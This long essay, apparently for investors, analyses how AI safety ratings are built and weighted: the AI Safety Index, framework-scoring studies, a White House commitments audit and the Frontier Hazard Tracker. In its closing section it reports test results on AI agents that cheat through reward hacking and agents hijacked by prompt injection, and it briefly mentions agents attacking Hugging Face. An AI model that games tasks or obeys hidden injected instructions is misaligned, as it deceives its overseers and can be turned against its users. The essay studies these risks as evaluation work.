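Companies can't opt out of the index. The institute chose nine companies using a public leaderboard of model quality, and checked that they were still investing in frontier models. It also made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one company. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI), the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud belong to much larger listed companies, so the parent companies' shareholders get a grade for only part of what they own.

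The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): how the developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test them too.
- Current Harms (9): results on model tests, protections such as watermarks, safety incidents and military work.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the developer's published framework.
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
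- Governance & Accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): what the developer publishes, signs and supports politically.

Most of the evidence is public. It includes research papers, policies, interviews with executives, news reports, and system cards (developers' descriptions of a new model and its tests). The staff add answers from a company survey and arrange everything on grading sheets, with one row or column per company. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, several weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

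Seven outside experts then grade the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer grades every company from A to F in each domain they know. They don't grade individual indicators, and they decide for themselves how much each indicator matters.

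Each letter grade has a fixed meaning. In Risk Assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests with independent review, and an F means no credible assessment. All nine companies could therefore get an A, or all could fail, whereas GRESB always gives five stars to a fifth of its participants.

An A in this domain would be hard to get at present. One indicator covers human uplift trials, which compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help. None of the nine companies had reported one for its flagship model under review, although Anthropic had run them on an earlier model. Another indicator covers whether outside experts check the company's own safety evaluations, and the grading sheet has no evidence of this for any company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still got a C+.

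Letting reviewers use their judgement makes it harder for a company to earn a good grade with an empty policy. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, for example, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. But outsiders can't reconstruct a grade, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. It may be better in most of them, or reviewers' general impression of the company may have influenced each grade, like the rater effect that Berg and his colleagues found in ESG ratings.

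### Turning six grades into one score

The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Letters become numbers on the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's published domain grades give this result:

| Domain | Anthropic's grade | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
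| Current Harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance & Accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | B+ | 3.3 |
| Average | | 2.55 |

The published score is 2.66. The difference probably comes from rounding, because the institute appears to round each average down to a letter grade. If the reviewers' average for Current Harms was 2.9, for instance, the scorecard would show a B-, which the table above counts as 2.7. The same calculation gives a figure below the published score for all nine companies, which is consistent with rounding down. Rounding down also explains why Anthropic's overall grade is a C+, although 2.66 is much closer to a B-. The institute isn't entirely consistent, since its scorecard gives OpenAI a C for a score of 2.28 but its results chapter gives the same score a C+.

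Each domain therefore counts for one sixth (16.7%) of the total, however many indicators it contains. Indicators have no fixed weights, but if reviewers treated all the indicators in a domain equally, each one in Safety Frameworks would count for 4.2% of the total and each one in Information Sharing for 1.7%.

### What the 37 indicators measure

Policy indicators, as defined earlier, include disclosures, but the index has so many disclosure indicators that the table below counts them separately. An outcome indicator depends on how models performed in tests or on what happened to people. A company can satisfy a disclosure indicator by publishing or reporting something, or by taking a public position. All other indicators count as policy, including those on rules, plans, safeguards, testing programmes and signed commitments.

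| Domain | Policy | Disclosure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance & Accountability | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Information Sharing | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 10 | 6 |

The six outcome indicators are four sets of model tests, the company's record of safety incidents, and its record with employees who raise concerns. Two of the disclosure indicators cover how openly a company explains its methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities and whether it publishes its whistleblowing system. The other eight are all the Information Sharing indicators except those for signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit.

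Some of these choices are debatable. The institute describes the whole Current Harms domain as covering demonstrated outcomes, and counting it that way would raise the number of outcome indicators from six to ten. But the domain includes indicators such as whether a company trains its models on users' conversations by default, which is a setting the company chose. Many of the policy indicators also require real work, such as testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, which takes far more effort than writing a policy about it.

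With indicators weighted equally within each domain, policy indicators would account for about 66% of the total score, disclosure for 20% and outcomes for 13%. A company could then gain a lot by publishing more, without changing its models. If xAI raised its Information Sharing grade from a D to Anthropic's B+, its total would rise by about 0.38 points, moving it from an F to roughly a D and ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

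In practice, reviewers probably gave outcomes more weight than this. xAI's model matched Google DeepMind's average on three of the four sets of model tests and did better on the fourth, but xAI got an F in Current Harms and Google DeepMind got a C. The main reason seems to be that xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including around 23,000 depicting children, according to researchers the institute cites.

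Reviewers gave Meta a D- in this domain, based on less evidence about outcomes. The institute had no results for Meta's flagship model on any of the four sets of tests, so reviewers had to rely on Meta's incidents, settings and military work.

### What the survey asks, and who answers

The institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April to fill gaps in what they publish. Nearly half the questions concern whistleblowing policies. The rest cover external testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and general safety practices and teams. For the 2026 edition, the institute added detail on whether outside testers have financial or other ties to the developer.

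Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, though xAI had answered for every previous edition. Reviewers graded these four from public evidence, so companies don't automatically get a zero for not answering.

The institute and its reviewers treat missing evidence in different ways. If a company doesn't say whether customers can retrain its frontier model, the institute assumes they can't, which is the safer possibility. In Governance, some reviewers found too little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The second approach could benefit a company that keeps its problems private.

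External testing before release is a good indicator for judging whether answering the survey can raise a grade. OpenAI gave details that outsiders would have struggled to find:

- Its outside testers had access to a model for two to three weeks at most.
- Some could use a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests.
- OpenAI offers to pay all of them, although some decline.
- Testers usually need its approval to publish results from before the release.

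The institute attributes OpenAI's lead in Risk Assessment partly to its varied external testing, so these answers probably helped.

Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no such testing, and it got an F in the domain. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral also got Fs, though for them the sheet records only that there was no public mention of any testing. Answering honestly therefore seems not to have helped Z.ai on this indicator. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute criticised it for leaving that period largely unassessed. So a company gains most from the survey when it has good practices that it hasn't yet published. The institute can't verify the answers and has to assume companies' official accounts are true.

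Answering the survey also helps directly, because one of the ten Information Sharing indicators is whether a company completed it. With equal weights, full credit would add about 0.07 points to the total. That small gain could have decided whether Z.ai (0.88) or Alibaba Cloud (0.87) came fifth, and could have lifted xAI from 0.65 to about 0.72, just above the 0.7 needed for a D-.

The sheet on incidents may contain a mistake. It appears to list survey answers about emergency drills and model rollbacks in Alibaba Cloud's row, even though Alibaba Cloud didn't respond to the survey. The answers may be Z.ai's, since the institute credits Z.ai with meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents. The two companies' scores are only 0.01 points apart, so a misplaced answer could affect their order.

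### The 2026 scores and what changed

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Answered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
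| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Credit for answering can't explain most of that result, since Meta's lead over Alibaba Cloud is several times what the survey indicator could add to a score. More likely, companies with better practices are more willing to describe them.

The three leaders got their best grades for Information Sharing and their worst for Existential Safety, where no company got more than a D+ and six failed. Reviewers said that even the leaders had no explicit strategy for keeping control of far more capable AI. This has been a weakness for some time. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (December 2025) reported that no company had a robust strategy for controlling superintelligence. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, highlighted that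 Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst possible grades.

The index covered seven companies in Summer 2025, then added Alibaba Cloud in the winter and Mistral in 2026. The main news in the Summer 2025 edition was that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind, according to Hardin (2025) in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. The order at the top hasn't changed since then, but between the last two editions Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

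These changes in grade may not reflect changes in conduct. OpenAI missed keeping its C+ by 0.02 points. In 2026 the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use, both in the domain where xAI got an F. Without them xAI might have fallen less, though it had also stopped answering the survey. The other 35 of the 37 indicators were unchanged, and six of the seven reviewers had served before, so the editions are still easier to compare than WBA's counts of AI disclosures.

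Reviewers seem to have applied the military indicator unevenly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral all have defence contracts or partnerships, but the institute says that reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They criticised Anthropic partly over a reported link between its model and an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the link, and its chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the system. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, calls it a contradiction that the top-ranked company faces this question. But the top grade was only a C+, so a company can rank first in the index and still have serious problems.

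### Weakened promises to halt

The most important change in 2026 was that the leading developers had weakened earlier promises to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each made some form of commitment to pause development if a model came close to a dangerous level of capability and the safeguards weren't ready. The institute found that all four had since weakened or abandoned these pledges:

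- Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do.
- OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also retreated from its pause commitments, though the institute gives less detail.

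This became the main news about the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted it as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. According to 민's *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (2026), Russell, one of the reviewers, said companies were backing away from promises to release new systems only with adequate safeguards.

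The retreat had a modest effect on the scores at most. No indicator measures whether a company has kept its promise to halt, so reviewers could consider the retreat only as part of a wider grade. One reviewer wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, a B-, because reviewers found it the most detailed. Even if the retreat lowered Anthropic's grade in that domain by a full letter, its total score would have fallen by only 0.17 points.

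The developers' argument for making the promise conditional is that if the most careful company stops and its competitors don't, it may lose its influence while the danger arrives almost as soon. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option to slow down or pause if other leading developers, including those in China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

The panel replies that such conditions let every company wait for the others, which encourages a race to the bottom. The institute adds that the companies haven't defined what would trigger a joint pause, what would end it, or who would decide. The disagreement depends largely on whether others would follow a company that paused alone. The index can't settle that, but it could separately record when a developer withdraws a promise that earlier earned it credit.

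### Open models and Chinese developers

Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai let anyone download their frontier models, and users can then remove the safety training. The institute counts this against them in the indicator on protecting safeguards. A developer of open models could object that openness also has safety benefits, because outside researchers can study the model directly and power is less concentrated in a few companies. The institute does recognise one benefit of openness. In the privacy indicator, it gives companies credit for models that users can run on their own machines.

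This objection explains little of why Mistral ranked last. Its model had the worst average on all four sets of model tests, whereas Z.ai's model, also open, had the best average on one of them. Mistral also has no published safety framework, and reviewers found that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, both of which it could fix while keeping its models open.

The comparison with Chinese companies is harder. American developers often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers are legally required to register algorithms, label AI-generated content and assess security before release, and often prepare early for draft rules. The institute says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises or to follow rules that aren't yet in force. It also accepts that Chinese companies' lack of voluntary commitments may partly reflect their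 legal system. A security assessment that a company shares only with its regulator would do little to raise its grade.

To reduce this bias, the institute gives reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain. The rules help Chinese companies on some indicators, such as watermarking, where all three get credit because a national standard requires labels. But China has no binding national rules on assessing frontier risks such as biological weapons or loss of control, so the legal difference is a weak excuse for an F in Risk Assessment. The institute thinks Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's grades already reflect Chinese regulation more than any leadership on safety by the companies.

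### The institute's own campaigns

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to regulate the companies it grades. The announcements listed with its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* include a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation that began in February 2026. The institute also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside trade unions, religious groups and other campaigners. Its home page lists the index among these projects.

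The Future of Life Institute's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, uses the results to argue for new laws. At the launch of the Winter 2025 edition, he complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and that they lobbied against binding standards, according to The American Bazaar. He responded to the 2026 results by saying that voluntary promises aren't enough. Low grades support the case for new laws, so the institute has a reason to prefer them.

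Two indicators also reward companies for agreeing with campaigners. One covers whether a company supports AI safety regulation, and the other whether it has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. With equal weights, the two would make up 3.3% of the total. Lobbying against safety laws is reasonable evidence about a company, but an investor who opposes those laws would want a score that excludes it.

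The institute has some protection against bias because the outside panel sets the grades and the institute publishes the evidence and survey answers. It says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, although at least two of them lead or founded advocacy groups. Campaigners have more reason to make the whole industry look bad than to put one company ahead of another, so any bias would probably lower the grades overall more than it would change the ranking. The ranking matters more to an investor choosing between the companies.

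It is also unclear whether the index changes what companies do. A low grade could help safety staff inside a company argue for more money or for publishing a policy, and the fact that five companies answered the survey suggests that someone there cares about the result. But the developers published fuller safety frameworks as European and American legal deadlines approached, and Meta's attitude to risk changed after a leadership reshuffle, so little of either change can be attributed to the index. All four companies that weakened their promises to halt had already appeared in at least two editions of the index.

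The institute's recommendations would allow a better test. The institute gives each company a short list of changes, such as limiting OpenAI executives' power to overrule the company's internal safety advisers. Later editions could record which changes each company made and whether it had already planned them. If companies mostly adopted the recommendations to produce a new document, that would suggest the index works much as GRESB has, by getting companies to produce what earns points.

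## Scoring safety frameworks and the keeping of promises

A developer's promises don't always match what it does or what it discloses. It might promise to test its models every three months and then skip the tests, or it might test them every week and tell nobody. The AI Safety Index combines promises, conduct and disclosure in its grades, but two other studies from 2025, both by researchers rather than investors, are narrower and more detailed. One scores what developers have promised in their safety frameworks, and the other looks for published evidence that companies kept promises they had made to the White House.

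### Sixty-five criteria for a document

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised March 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had committed at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish them. Six others, including Mistral and Z.ai, had made the same commitment but published nothing, so the researchers left them out. As a result, Cohere, a Canadian developer whose framework has little detail, comes last with 8%, while Mistral has no score.

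The criteria come from an earlier paper, co-written by three of the researchers, on adapting risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In this approach, a company decides how much harm it is willing to risk, then sets its danger thresholds and safeguards to stay within that limit. For example, once a model can help someone carry out a large cyberattack, the company might require that attempts to trick the model past its safeguards succeed less than 1% of the time.

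The researchers turned this approach into 65 criteria in four areas, each of which counts for a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and how it works out the way each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company accepts, and what would show that a model is near the limit.
- Risk treatment: the safeguards, the evidence that they work, and continued monitoring.
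- Risk governance: who decides, who can object, and who checks.

Within each area, the researchers set the weights according to their own judgement of what matters. To find how much a single criterion counts for, one has to multiply the weights of all the groups it belongs to. How often a company tests its models makes up 25% of a group on dangerous capabilities. That group makes up 40% of a larger one on monitoring, which makes up half of risk treatment. So testing frequency counts for 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.25% of the total. The same calculation gives these weights:

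| Criterion | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Covers the main risks in the research literature | 5% |
| Halts development if safeguards fall short | 3.25% |
| Commits to a testing frequency | 1.25% |
| Has an executive risk officer | 0.8% |
| Has a strong "tone from the top" | 0.8% |
| Lets outside testers report without interference | 0.2% |

A company earns more for listing the right dangers than for promising to halt. Having a risk officer counts for no more than the tone set by the leadership. xAI scored 50% on tone, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". All 65 criteria are policy indicators, because a company can satisfy each one with written statements.

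### How a sentence becomes a score

The researchers mark a framework against a checklist for each criterion, giving it 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. For testing frequency, they look for a schedule based on both time and how much computing power goes into a model, with reasons for the choice.

Amazon got 0% for writing that it evaluates its models "on an ongoing basis", including during training and before release. Anthropic promised a full round of tests whenever a model's effective computing power (which also counts better training methods) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to a trained model. It got 100%, which added 1.25 points to its total. Naver, a South Korean company, got 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance grew sixfold.

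Even a checklist this detailed requires judgement. Google DeepMind got 10% for promising "regular" evaluations, while Amazon got 0% for wording that was hardly less specific. The researchers define 0% as not mentioning the subject at all, so Amazon arguably deserved 10% as well. That would have added only about a tenth of a point to its total, but the scoring required the same kind of choice 780 times.

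Companies also lose points for writing "may" instead of "will". In February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, but in its August version it wrote only that it may do so. Google DeepMind used to define one danger threshold partly by whether a model could, for instance, double the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. In its next version it referred only to "historical rates". Both changes lowered the companies' scores. These comparisons are probably the most useful part of the study for investors, because a rewritten sentence is easy to miss in a long policy.

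Stelling and colleagues published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score, so anyone can check their work. This isn't possible with the confidential grades behind the AI Safety Index. But the published details also give companies a guide to rewriting their frameworks. Amazon could gain 1.25 points by copying Anthropic's testing schedule into its own policy, even if it never changed how often it tests.

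### The best parts of twelve frameworks

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. With the same weights, a company that matched the highest score earned by any company on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Highest company | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
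| Risk treatment | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The combined framework would include, for example, G42's management risk committee, OpenAI's safety advisory group and Anthropic's executive in charge of its scaling policy. The researchers see the 54% as evidence that companies could promise much more than they do, since another company has already made each promise they lack.

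This argument is strongest for governance, where the gap between the median and the combined score is largest. Banks have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and investors already know how to ask for them. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks had no internal audit of AI risks, and only G42, an Emirati company, had properly set up a management risk committee. Risk analysis is harder to improve by copying. No company stated its acceptable risk as both a probability and a severity, such as a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage, and the methods to support such a figure for AI may not exist yet.

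The 54% may still overstate what a leading developer could easily promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers consider the frontier leaders. Such a company can more easily promise a strict response to dangerous capabilities if its models are unlikely to have them soon. The combined score also doesn't account for how hard it would be to carry out all the promises at once.

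The researchers deliberately compared a young industry with the practices of much older ones and call their criteria aspirational, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it has done a third of what is needed to be safe. The score is also out of date, because it applies to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. The company replaced that version in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause on its own, and so had a different framework when investors bought shares at the listing in November 2026.

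### The study and SaferAI's ratings

The researchers did this work at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management and rates AI companies. They describe SaferAI's October 2024 ratings as the first version of their study. Those ratings were based on everything a company had published, including research papers and system cards. The 2025 study covers only the frameworks, so its percentages shouldn't be read as an update of the earlier ones.

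The researchers gave three reasons for the change. A framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a paper may describe something a company did once. Large companies publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage. And system cards vary too much in detail, even between models from one company.

This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out some real safety work. In 2022 Anthropic described how it had people attack its models to find unexpected problems. Its framework includes no promise to continue this work, so it scored 0% for searching for unknown risks. The researchers who scored it couldn't know whether the work was continuing or had been a single experiment.

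The researchers disclose that SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Even if they didn't favour G42, a company advised by the people who wrote the criteria is likely to write a framework that meets more of them.

### Promises that can't be broken

A company can score well for what its framework says without following it. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card (also called a system card), although it had committed to sharing test results. The framework it published the next month got 75% for reporting risks publicly, and no company scored higher. Stelling and colleagues cite the missing model card as an example of what their scores can't capture. A company can also score poorly but work more carefully than its framework requires.

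A company could also follow its framework and still be unsafe. It could set a precise danger threshold so high that a model would become dangerous before reaching it, or hire an auditor without the right expertise. The researchers check whether the framework includes a threshold and an auditor, but they don't assess whether the threshold is low enough or the auditor is qualified.

Precise promises also have a disadvantage, because outsiders can tell when a company breaks them. Suppose developer P promises to test its models every three months but tests them every four, while developer V promises "regular" tests and runs them once a year. A rater who checked only whether companies kept their word would rank V above P, because P broke its promise and V didn't. But P tests three times as often, and on the testing criterion it might get about 90% and V about 10%.

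Developers can also escape a precise promise by changing it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published the month after it released the model. A week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic weakened the protection against insiders in the security standard that the model had to meet. A better understanding of the danger could justify such a change, but the timing gives outsiders reason to be suspicious. The researchers recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, and credit Anthropic with explaining its 2026 revision at length.

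California's SB 53 may further discourage precision. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A developer's lawyers might therefore prefer "may" to "will", even though a rating rewards "will". The fine is tiny for Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. A public finding that it had broken its own safety policy could cost it far more.

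An investor can get around this problem by asking what each company did. P and V can both answer "How many times did you test this model last year, and when?", and their answers can be compared whatever each company promised.

### Looking for evidence of conduct

Wang, Huang and colleagues came closer to judging conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The White House obtained eight commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments cover testing, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding people who report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI to help solve society's biggest problems.

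The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. They gave a company one point for each indicator if they found enough evidence in what it had published by 31 December 2024. A company's score is its points divided by 30, so each indicator has the same weight of 3.3 percentage points.

Some of the wording needed a lot of interpretation. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. The researchers decided that, to earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it.

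OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the evidence cut-off. The average was 53%. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 75.6% of the time. The team calls this substantial agreement, though two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

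### Missing evidence and free points

The researchers gave a company zero on an indicator if they found no evidence or too little. They acknowledge that some companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven in private and still score badly. Investors can therefore conclude from a zero only that outsiders can't confirm the company kept its promise.

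The difference matters most for the security of model weights, since publishing too much about security can help a thief. Eleven of the 16 companies got no points there, and none got all three. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits their other results, because the five companies that scored got at most two of the three points each, so the average across all 16 can't exceed 21%. The researchers argue that many companies could disclose more without harming their security, since at least one company published enough to earn the point for each of the three indicators.

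Companies could also earn points on indicators that didn't apply to them. Four indicators concern labelling AI-generated sound and images, and all eight companies that made no models that generate sound or images got full marks on them. A company that earned 11 of the 30 points, four of them this way, would have scored 27% instead of 37% if the researchers had left those indicators out.

The researchers used only evidence from the companies themselves and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They thought this made the comparison fairer because each company controls what it publishes. But it also meant that a newspaper report that a company had ignored its own safety team couldn't lower its score. The researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also did something that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with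 child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### What Forum membership shows

The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

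Membership explains little of this gap directly. It helped companies earn the point for belonging to a group that shares information on risks, but that point is worth only 3.3 percentage points. The Forum also publishes guidance that could help its members keep such promises. The gap more likely exists because the companies that founded or joined the Forum already had larger safety teams and published more.

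Wang and colleagues also found that early signatories did better, averaging 69.0% compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September 2023. These two findings largely overlap, because the first seven signatories were the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection, which never joined the Forum, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is limited evidence, but its score suggests that signing early made little difference by itself.

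Eight companies appear in both studies, in nearly the same order:

| Company | Evidence of keeping White House promises | Strength of framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The percentages in the first column are much higher mainly because a company could earn a full point with modest evidence for a vague promise. For the second column, researchers compared each promise with demanding standards from other industries. Companies rank in a similar order in both columns, which might mean that those that make strong promises also keep them. But both studies reward companies that publish a lot, which could also explain the similarity.

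Neither study shows that a promise changed what a company did. OpenAI might have tested its models just as much if the White House had never asked. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show they had been met, apply only to companies they make sense for, and require each company to report what it did, for example after six months.

### Checklists and expert judgement

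A year before these studies, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, had proposed relying on expert judgement instead. They suggested that experts grade each framework from A to F on seven criteria:

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Is the company likely to follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff responsible |
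| Can outsiders check? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

The rubric's 21 indicators are prompts for the experts, not a checklist. To judge a framework's credibility, an expert would ask whether there is a clear explanation of how it would prevent a catastrophe, whether evidence supports that explanation, and whether other experts agree. The three researchers didn't grade any companies themselves.

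Stelling and colleagues' checklist and the rubric would score some frameworks very differently. A company that set its danger threshold far too high could do well on the checklist because the threshold is clear, but experts using the rubric should give it a poor grade for credibility. They should also mark down a company for promising safeguards that nobody knows how to build, whereas a checklist may give credit for the ambition.

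Relying on expert judgement also has drawbacks. Alaga and colleagues would ideally like more than 20 experts to take part in a survey, but few people know enough about the subject, and the AI Safety Index has only seven reviewers. Experts may disagree about what separates a B from a C. A company that gets a C for robustness may not know what to change, whereas the checklist gives it a specific suggestion for every lost point.

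The proposal includes two ways to improve on a simple survey. In a Delphi study, experts grade the frameworks separately, read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them and then revise their grades. This can correct mistakes, though some experts may follow the most prominent participant. In an audit, the graders also see confidential documents and interview staff, which would give them much better evidence of whether a company keeps its promises. Audits cost more and require the company's full cooperation.

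Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, since a framework with an F for credibility and robustness wouldn't deserve praise even if it got As for everything else. They suggest that graders who want one number multiply the scores for the three questions instead of averaging them. If one framework scores 0.2 for effectiveness and 1 on the other two questions, and another scores 0.7 on all three, the first has a higher average (0.73 compared with 0.70) but a lower product (0.20 compared with 0.34).

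The suggested formula also gives each question a weight, but multiplying by the weights would not change the ranking, because every company's score would change by the same factor. To make effectiveness count for more, graders would have to raise its score to a power, for example by squaring it.

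## Measuring results: model tests, audits and incidents

A rating needs outcome indicators to measure how a developer's models behave, not just what the developer has promised. These are harder to get for AI than for buildings with energy meters. A rater could use independent model tests, the findings of auditors who see confidential records, or the number of safety incidents. Model tests are the most developed option, because outsiders can already run the same test on many companies' models.

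### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests and protects AI systems, released the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of test results, around the start of December 2026. It covers 17 model tests and has reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests, run them on new models and publish every result. They keep the test items private to keep them out of models' training data.

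Several of the tests are for agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. The reward-hacking test measures how often an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. NIST, the American standards agency, traces this cheating to training, where a model may find an unintended solution that earns a high reward. The prompt-injection test measures how often an attacker can take over an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Other tests measure how easily people can get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

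OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst. This is fair for prompt injection, where attackers had a 94.3% chance of compromising Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL over 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. It is less accurate for cheating, where open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst but the closed models Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated even more.

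Gray Swan has business ties to the companies it tests. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that it serves OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and ByteDance, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan also developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia. UA.News reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has the final say on the conclusions. The results don't suggest simple favouritism, since Google, SpaceXAI and Nvidia all have models that rank near the bottom in some tests.

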